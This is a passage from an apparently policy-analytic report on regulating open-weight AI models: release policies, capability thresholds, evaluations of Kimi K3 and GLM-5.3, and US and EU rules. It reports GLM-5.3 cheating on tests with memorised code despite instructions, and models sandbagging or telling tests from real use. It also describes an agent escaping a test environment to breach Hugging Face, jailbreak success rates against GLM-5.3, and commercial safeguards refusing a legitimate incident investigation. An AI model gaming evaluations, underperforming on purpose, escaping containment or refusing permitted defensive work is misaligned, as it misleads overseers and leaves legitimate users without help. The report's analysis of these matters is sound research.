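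Bengio and colleagues' warning about a series of acceptable releases applies to the third premise. A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 shows how this could happen. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek would compare each new model with the strongest open model and with the leading closed ones, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control.

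If the model is weaker than the best open model in an area, DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. If it matches or beats the best open model but falls short of the leading closed models, the company must compare the model's risks with fixed red lines, reduce those risks, consider a phased release and get approval from an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed models in any area, DeepSeek can publish the weights only if it has documented a safety margin below the red lines.

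If DeepSeek publishes a model from the middle group, that model becomes the new best open model, and a slightly weaker one can then be released under standard procedures, without the red-line analysis. Each such release raises the level of capability allowed in a routine release, even though nobody has decided that the new level is safe. DeepSeek would also test every open model without its server-side filters, according to ChinaTechNews. This test is less demanding than OpenAI's because it measures the model as people download it, not as they might retrain it.

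The policy's status is also unclear, because DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, according to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026).

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's paper turns the premise about substitutes into a mathematical model with three groups: sophisticated attackers such as state agencies, opportunistic attackers with few resources, and scattered defenders. A developer has already trained a model that is useful for both attack and defence. It can offer the model only through a service, give selected defenders early access before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost none.

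The paper scores each policy by its total effect on welfare, W:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

Here b is the flow of benefits, such as privacy and competition, and H is the expected harm at time t. The discount rate ρ gives later years less weight, and I is a one-off cost for irreversible losses. Harm rises with the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do, and opportunistic misuse adds further harm.

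The effect of publishing a model's weights depends mainly on how quickly each group would find a substitute if the developer withheld the model. A group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives the group the model immediately, so it raises the group's expected capability after t years by q × e^(−λt), where q is how useful the model is to the group.

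Withholding a model's weights gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access over defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both groups, publishing the weights helps defenders more. The table shows results one year ahead, with q set to 1.

| Case | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Publication adds for attackers | Publication adds for defenders |
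|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers (Commey's example) | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Commey's baseline | 13 months | 17 months | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Fast attackers (the example reversed) | 8 months | 5 years | 0.22 | 0.82 |

If attackers are slow to obtain a comparable model, withholding weights works as its supporters intend. After a year, an attacker has an 82% chance of still not having one, while most defenders do. If attackers are fast, the same policy mainly holds back defenders. This second case is plausible because an intelligence agency can steal weights, distil a hosted model or buy access through intermediaries, while a small hospital's IT department will do none of these.

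Two things can overturn the result. The first is how useful the model is to each side. In another of Commey's examples, attackers find a substitute in six months on average and defenders in two years, but the model is five times as useful to the attackers, so publication adds more to them (0.68) than to the defenders (0.61). The second is the opportunists, who have almost no other way to get such a model, so publication gives them nearly the model's full value. Worries about this group remain even though a foreign army would have got the capability anyway.

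A head start for selected defenders works only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the weights are released. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do no better. With the baseline averages of about five months for selected defenders and 13 for attackers, the same formula gives a one-year head start roughly a 70% chance. The length of the head start therefore matters less than how quickly defenders can use it.

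Commey also ran the full model with 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a defenders' head start in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control came out best in 32.3% of combinations, nearly as often as safeguarded weights. The level of opportunistic misuse also had a large effect, with permanent control coming out best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest.

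The inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured how long real attackers or defenders take to find a substitute, so the model cannot show whether a particular release is wise. It does show that "attackers will get it anyway" is an incomplete argument until someone says which attackers, how soon, and how long defenders would have to wait.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

The industry letter argues that broad access favours defence. It says that defenders need similarly capable models to detect and rehearse attacks if attackers use advanced AI, and that open weights let many teams find and fix flaws. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

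In his statement for Anthropic, Amodei says access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He is most worried about biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as with Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop Covid vaccines.

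The two sides are mostly talking about different fields. The letter's security argument is about software, where a defender with the same model as the attacker can find the same flaw and sometimes fix it within days. Even there, the defender's advantage is uncertain. Commey notes that a patch protects nobody until people have checked and installed it, and that finding one weak component is different from securing a whole system. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes reports of flaws found with the help of AI to the organisations that need to fix them. The announcement included no figures on how quickly those organisations fix the flaws.

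Amodei has the stronger case on biology, because a hospital can't manufacture and distribute a vaccine in a week, however much access it has to a model. His example still assumes a model that can provide that much help, and he wants models tested before release to see whether they can. But the weights are published as a single file, so a developer that releases a model for its value in cyber defence also releases whatever knowledge of viruses it contains. The decision to publish should therefore depend on the most dangerous field, unless the developer can leave that knowledge out. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules as a promising way to make open weights safer.

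Both sides have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when models are free, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Commey observes that a developer can gain from too much restriction or too much openness, since others bear much of the harm either way.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place to download open models. In July 2026 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its staff had records of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to use AI agents to work out what had happened and which login details were at risk.

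Commey recounts that Hugging Face's team first tried to analyze the records with leading models through commercial services. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that had misclassified the investigation as an attack. It did not name the providers, though most leading commercial models are American. The team finished the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so no outside provider saw the evidence.

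OpenAI, an American company, traced the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards. In a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues from this episode that the new risks fit poorly into a division between open and closed models, or between American and Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese open weights would not have prevented the attack, but it would have removed the tool that Hugging Face used.

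The case is good evidence that safeguards can block legitimate defenders who need to act quickly. It is weaker evidence for publishing powerful models, because nobody measured how often the commercial models refused or how much GLM-5.2 contributed, and another open model might have done as well. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it would handle attack code, but CAISI's testers found the same behavior worrying when it refused none of their exploit-building tasks.

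AI developers can help investigators without giving everyone the same model. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which providers lift some safeguards for identified responders and log what they do, or a vetted model that responders host themselves without its developer having to publish it. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a self-hosted model ready as a fallback.

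### Degrees of openness

A developer chooses when to publish a model's weights. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it, while DeepSeek released R1's weights on the day of the announcement. Tencent offered Hy4 before publishing its weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Until the weights are published, the developer can still fix or withdraw the model, so this period is the last good time for outside tests. A developer can also keep the weights closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026).

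Licences can limit what people may do with the weights, but they are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's Llama models even though the licence prohibited it. A licence has more effect on a large hosting company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, than on a criminal or a foreign army.

Hardware can limit who runs an open-weight model. The smaller version of gpt-oss needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it themselves. Most will use it through a hosting company, which can keep records, add filters and close accounts. A government can regulate that company even if the developer is outside its jurisdiction.

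Hosting therefore restores some of the control that publication gives up. Commey's model suggests that this control is most valuable against opportunistic attackers, who gain the most from open weights and are unlikely to own 64 AI chips. But a small hospital that wants to defend itself is also unlikely to own that many, while a hostile state can buy or rent what it needs.

Regulating hosts is also an imperfect way to control models. Customers who rent bare machines and install the model themselves need not show the cloud company any prompts. If one country's rules are strict, customers can move to hosts elsewhere, where regulators may see even less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* makes this argument against restrictions that offer people no supervised alternative. It also cites a count that found public cloud facilities with the necessary kind of chip in only 30 countries, so an agreement among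 a fairly small number of governments could cover much of the market.

Running a capable model also takes less hardware over time. DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside R1, and free tools let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. The same paper cites Stanford University figures showing that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. If costs keep falling at a similar rate, models as capable as Kimi K3 will eventually run on an office computer, where no hosting company can see what people ask them.

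## What capability measures reveal about risk

The availability of a model's weights shows who can run it, but regulators need some measure of capability to know what it can do. The main candidates are the computing power used to train the model, its scores on general tests, its scores on tests of a particular dangerous skill, and how much help a member of the public can get from it while its safeguards are running. These measures often give conflicting results, as they did for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

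### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Lawmakers like this measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, and so knows by then whether a law will apply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later training by the developer. Developers must publish a report on each new covered model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

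More training usually makes a better model, but the count leaves out a lot. Take an invented company that trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, with 40 billion parameters at work on each token. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations, C, from the active parameters, N, and the training tokens, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D = 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24

The company then trains the model on 500 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model. Finally, it trains the model by trial and error on difficult tasks, which in this example takes nearly three times as many operations as the first run.

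| Stage | Operations | Running total | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training run | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7% |
| Distillation | 1.2 × 10^23 | 7.3 × 10^24 | 7% |
| Later training | 2 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 27% |

Training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" could make the student much more capable while leaving it far below the compute threshold. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, none of them count towards the student's total. Counting the operations the teacher used to write its answers would hardly change that total. Counting the teacher's whole training run would put the student over the threshold, but it would do the same to every tiny model trained on those answers. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, before the amendments, took a middle course by also covering a model distilled from a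 frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has shown how much later training can add to a model's capability. *GLM-5.3*, the model card published with the weights, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to later training on the same base model. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier. The card gives no figure for training compute, which outsiders can only estimate, so a regulator would depend heavily on what Z.ai chose to declare.

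Compute thresholds also cover harmless models. A developer could leave dangerous material out of a model's training, as Tencent says it did with Hy4, and the model would still be covered if training used 10^26 operations.

### General scores and dangerous skills

Tests of the finished model avoid these problems, but the choice of test matters a lot. The table gives some of the scores in Z.ai's card. The last column shows the best score among the closed American models that Z.ai included.

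| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Best US closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General computer tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.8 |
| Difficult academic questions, with tools (HLE) | 54.7 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

A rule based on general computer tasks would treat Kimi K3 and the best closed model the same, though the closed model is more than twice as good at building exploits. A test of hacking in general would also be too broad. GLM-5.3 scores highest at finding flaws but is well behind the closed models at turning them into attacks, which is closer to the harm regulators want to prevent.

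Z.ai ran many of these tests itself, so small differences in scores mean little. But its ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 agree with those that British and American government testers published.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI published their results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release Kimi K3's weights. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program, through reading and writing its memory, to running code of the attacker's choice.

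Kimi K3 scored 32% but achieved code execution, the last stage, on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models achieved it on about 20 on average. An average score can therefore look moderately alarming even when the model never completes the most dangerous step. A model could also score low overall because it fails at most flaws, yet fully exploit a few of them.

The institutes also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven in ten for the best closed models. Because the sample is small, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The average progress is firmer evidence of a gap. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading American models reached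 step 28.5.

The network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. Completing that route shows that a model can break into a small, weakly defended network once someone gives it a way in. It doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended bank.

The testers disabled the closed American models' system-level safeguards to find out the most the models could do, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out this difference and the wide margin of error on Kimi K3's overall cyber score, which is based on ExploitBench alone.

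The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3's abilities are so uneven. If Claude's safeguards blocked requests for exploits, Moonshot could have collected plenty of good answers from Claude about ordinary programming but very few about attacks. That would be a reason for American developers to keep such safeguards strict, but a company could still train the missing skill on its own.

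### GLM-5.3, with and without safeguards

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing its weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company said it would use the time to test and strengthen its controls.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers also found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000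 flaws in important software.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but others reached similar conclusions. CAISI had already described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach other machines on the network, and it wrote and repaired its own tools. It failed to complete the other ten, so its ability to attack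 a network still depends heavily on the network.

Safeguards can make a more capable model less useful to an attacker than a weaker one. The best closed models are better than GLM-5.3 at building exploits when testers switch off the closed models' safeguards. A criminal with an ordinary account can't do that, and might get more help from GLM-5.3. For an open-weight model, the relevant measure is ability without safeguards, since users can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China put the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at a few thousand dollars of computing. For a closed model, a regulator needs scores both with safeguards, to assess what customers can get, and without them, to assess what someone could do with stolen weights.

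### How far behind are the open models?

Testers usually express the gap in months. They look for an older closed model with similar scores and count the time between the two releases.

In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short hacking tasks. On long attacks against simulated networks, it only roughly matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. CAISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on hacking, but in general ability it matched GLM-5.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

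The estimates for GLM-5.3 are less precise. Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview implies a lag of about five months. Irregular had first seen the same kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which would make the lag about eight months. The House committees concluded that nobody can still assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. That is a sound warning against relying on any fixed number, but the evidence fits a lag of roughly four to eight months better than no lag.

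A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in ability. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. After a jump like that, an open model can be as many months behind as before but much further behind in ability. The institute warned that its July estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

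The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models that match them is most useful for estimating how long defenders have to prepare. If the lag is five months, a hospital has about five months to fix the flaws that today's best closed models can exploit before anyone can download a model that can exploit them too.

### Fixed thresholds age and relative thresholds move

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures progress in hacking by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its November 2025 estimate, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the faster rate, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year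 (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Progress may be faster still, since AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends.

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold at the level of today's best model. After a year at that rate, the threshold would be about a sixth of the new best model's horizon, and many ordinary products would be above it. A compute threshold covers more harmless models over time, because cheaper chips let more companies pass 10^26 operations. It also misses more dangerous models, because better training methods let companies build equally capable ones with less compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

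Whether an old threshold is wrong depends on the harm. The ability to exploit particular browser flaws becomes less dangerous once most people have installed the patches. But the ability to guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be as dangerous in 2030 as it is now, unless defences had improved greatly. The threshold for that ability would not be too low just because a hundred ordinary models could reach it by then.

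A relative threshold covers models close to the best one, for example every model within six months of it. This keeps the number of covered models manageable and directs testers to new abilities. But a model is no longer covered once rivals get far enough ahead, even though it is just as dangerous as before. The regulator also has to know which model is best. If a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, the regulator may set the threshold too low, and other developers cannot tell whether the rule applies to them.

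Relative thresholds suit arguments about marginal risk but are poorly suited to harms that would be unacceptable regardless of how many other models could cause them. DeepSeek's short-lived December policy combined a relative test with fixed red lines.

### A classified threshold

The US government's capability threshold is secret. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for testing how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

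Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building qualifies. If it does, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get it early. This is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence. The definition depends only on cyber capability, not on a model's origin or openness, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it.

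The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a classified benchmark limits transparency and lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Officials have done little to address this concern. They finalised the testing framework in August without disclosing the document or its metrics (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director has said the agency wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies are taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026).

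The government has good reason to keep some of its capability testing secret. Once test questions are public, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and a collection of the government's hardest hacking problems might help attackers. But the government could still publish which skills it tests and roughly what level brings a model under the rule, so that developers could plan for the rule and outsiders could notice if it changed.

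### How test results mislead

A low score may only mean that the testing did not bring out a model's full capability. Z.ai's card includes results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit tasks, with time limits of two and six hours per task. Kimi K3 solved 36 tasks under the shorter limit and 70 under the longer one. If controls applied to models that solved at least 50 tasks, the choice of time limit would determine whether they covered Kimi K3. UK AISI says its own results probably understate the open models' capabilities slightly, because it did not adapt its methods to those models.

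Attackers will make that effort, and they can add tools. The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's models were not the most capable open models for hacking at the time, so a threshold that covered only the most capable one would have missed the model the attacker used. A regulator would do better to test a model with the best tools available and retest it when the tools improve.

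High scores can also overstate a model's capability. Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A review of transcripts found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but this comparison can't reveal a real flaw that was in the program all along. In some runs the model found the flaw before it used its memory, so the 80% figure doesn't mean that four in five successes depended on memory.

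In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but the model repeatedly did so. Irregular has also seen closed models use memorised code. The wider problem of cheating is not limited to one model or country. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

A model that does badly on purpose is more worrying. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. A developer might also train a model to fail a known set of questions to keep it below a threshold. In either case, the model would look safe during testing and regain its skill afterwards.

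Testers can check whether a model has a skill that its score doesn't show by training it briefly on similar tasks. If the score rises sharply after a few examples, the model probably had the skill already. Anyone can try this on an open-weight model, but testers need the developer's cooperation for a closed one. Because the check can miss a skill, a low score is less reliable than a high score that testers have checked for cheating. A cautious regulator would therefore set the threshold some way below the level it considers dangerous.

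### Is capability the best attribute to regulate?

Capability is a better guide to the risk of misuse by third parties than origin or openness. A model that cannot build an exploit will not build one for any user, wherever it was made and however many people download it. But this argument holds only if the model has been tested for that particular skill. Officials can use training compute as a simple first filter to choose which models to examine, as long as they can also examine smaller models that later training or distillation has improved.

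Even a good capability test does not measure how people use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a substantial share of near-term cyber risk comes from how companies deploy and contain capable models. They point to the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI had not isolated the test environment properly. Capability still mattered, since a weaker model might not have found a way out. But the same model in a sealed environment would not have reached Hugging Face, and a rule that applied only at public release would have applied too late to prevent the break-in.

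Capability is a much poorer guide to the harms that users themselves face. A more capable model on the same server would expose the same user data. Models below the frontier can also have hidden behaviour. Political triggers often affected the small version of DeepSeek's R1 more than R1 itself, yet a high capability threshold would exclude the small version.

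## When capability rules exempt open weights

A government that regulates AI by capability must also decide how to treat capable models that anyone can download. The US export rule of January 2025 did not restrict published weights, however capable the model. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some obligations, unless they were trained with very large amounts of compute. The framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 covers only closed models whose developers volunteer them.

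| Rule | What brings a model under it | Closed models | Open models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | At least 10^26 training operations | Licence needed to send weights abroad | No control | Never formally repealed, but not enforced |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose use, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation, plus safety duties above 10^25 | Less documentation below 10^25, but the same safety duties above it | In force |
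| August 2026 framework | A secret level of hacking ability | Voluntary review before release | Left out | Finalised but unpublished |

### The US control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. Access through an API needed no new licence, so a customer in Brazil could keep using an American model that ran in Virginia.

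A company's access to the weights depended on where it was based. Companies from 18 favoured countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could generally receive them without a licence if they took specified security measures. For companies from most other countries, BIS would normally refuse a licence. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that this group included Poland and the Baltic states, which are American allies. Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, faced the strictest treatment.

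A model's country of origin mattered less, because the control also covered closed weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to US export rules.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models trained with less computation were already in use around the world and foreign companies could supply them. No model met the threshold in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

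The rule also covered distillation. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single "teacher" model, the developer had to count the operations the teacher had used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the teacher's entire training run as well. A model distilled from Claude could therefore cross the threshold when an identical one distilled from an open model would not. This provision would not have applied to the invented company described earlier, because distillation took less than 1% of its model's training operations.

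### How one open release frees closed models

BIS exempted published weights and closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if they could download a better one.

But the regulation does not compare the two models' abilities directly. Officials would first find the most advanced published model, using an aggregate of common benchmarks. They would then estimate R, the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train an equally capable model. A closed model whose training took fewer than R operations was exempt. If its training took C operations, its weights needed a licence only if:

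C ≥ 10^26 and C ≥ R

Suppose R starts at 6 × 10^25, so the threshold is 10^26. A company then publishes a much stronger model, and officials put the new R at 4.5 × 10^26. The table shows what happens to four invented closed models.

| Closed model | Training operations | Before the open release | After the open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
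| C | 4 × 10^26 | Controlled | Exempt |
| D | 9 × 10^26 | Controlled | Controlled |

One open-weight release has exempted three closed models from controls, and those models may belong to other companies. The open model could come from any country, so a Chinese laboratory could loosen American controls on American weights by publishing its own.

This makes sense if the three exempt models are weaker than the open one, but counting operations doesn't guarantee that. Model C's developer may have used unpublished methods to get more from its 4 × 10^26 operations, in which case the model could be better than the open one and still be exempt. BIS wrote elsewhere in the rule that secret improvements let closed developers build stronger models with the same computing power. A wasteful developer, on the other hand, could need a licence for a model that was worse than the open one.

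The mismatch would have grown over time. To give companies certainty, BIS specified that R should not fall as training methods improved. A company could therefore have used 2027 methods to train a model just below an R that officials had set in 2025, and then exported it, even though it was far better than the open model that justified the exemption.

Aggregate benchmarks can also mislead, because two models with similar general scores can differ greatly in a dangerous skill, as Kimi K3 and the best closed American model did in building exploits. If officials had relied on general scores, the publication of Kimi K3 could have exempted from controls closed weights that were much more useful to an attacker.

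An open release also loosened the rule for derivative models. A company could download a published model, train it further and keep the result closed without the control applying, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of R, whichever was higher (the rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25). In the example, this limit rises from 2.5 × 10^25 to about 1.1 × 10^26, so the company could do more than four times as much extra training.

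The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on catastrophic risks from AI, supported the rule, but its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recommended that BIS change how it defines controlled models in relation to open-weight ones.

MIRI sent its comments on 14 May 2025, one day after the Commerce Department announced that it would scrap the rule and write a new one. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

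Commerce never completed the repeal. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, later examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and that the instruction not to enforce it was itself a rule. In a mid-2026 review, another firm, Miller & Chevalier, found that BIS had still not formally rescinded the original rule.

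### Europe's relief ends at 10^25

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and those outside the EU need a representative there. Articles 53 and 54 exempt open-source models from the documentation and representative requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the data summary.

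This relief ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same for open and closed models. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less risky than presumed, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

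The invented model from earlier used 7.2 × 10^24 operations in its first training run, so a company that published it at that stage could claim the relief. Later training brought the total to 2.7 × 10^25, and the company could no longer claim it. Under the American rule, the company could have published either version freely.

To qualify for the relief, a model must have public weights and a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that impose extra terms on users above a certain size. Kimi K3's licence has extra terms for large hosting businesses, so the model probably does not qualify, whatever its training compute.

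The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could impose fines from 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Some of the duties have little effect once an open model is released. A developer cannot protect weights from theft after publishing them, and it may never hear about an incident on someone else's computer. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model, but this would remove the official download and not the existing copies. The Act can reduce the risk of an open release mainly by requiring the developer to test the model beforehand.

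### The August 2026 framework

On 4 August 2026, US officials previewed their testing framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The framework exempted open-weight models, but officials said they were considering whether to include them, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

The framework grew out of the June executive order, which includes a classified hacking benchmark. Developers can submit closed models for government review on agreed security terms. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the unpublished text states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

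The government gives up little with that disclaimer, since it could hardly recall the weights anyway. Leaving open models out of pre-release reviews is a bigger concession, because the developer's last chance to fix the model or decide not to publish it comes before release.

Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer their models to the US government. But this doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight developers such as Thinking Machines Lab, which might well volunteer. Open models can also be tested before their weights are released, since British and American government testers published results for Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due.

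### The reasons for an exemption

One reason for exempting open weights is that published information is hard to control. US export regulations already exclude most published technology, and requiring a licence to download a public file would burden honest users while attackers ignored it. But this reason applies only after publication. Before then, a regulator can talk to the single company that holds the file. The Diffusion Rule exempted publication itself as well as the published copies. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule did not "in any way inhibit the publication" of open weights.

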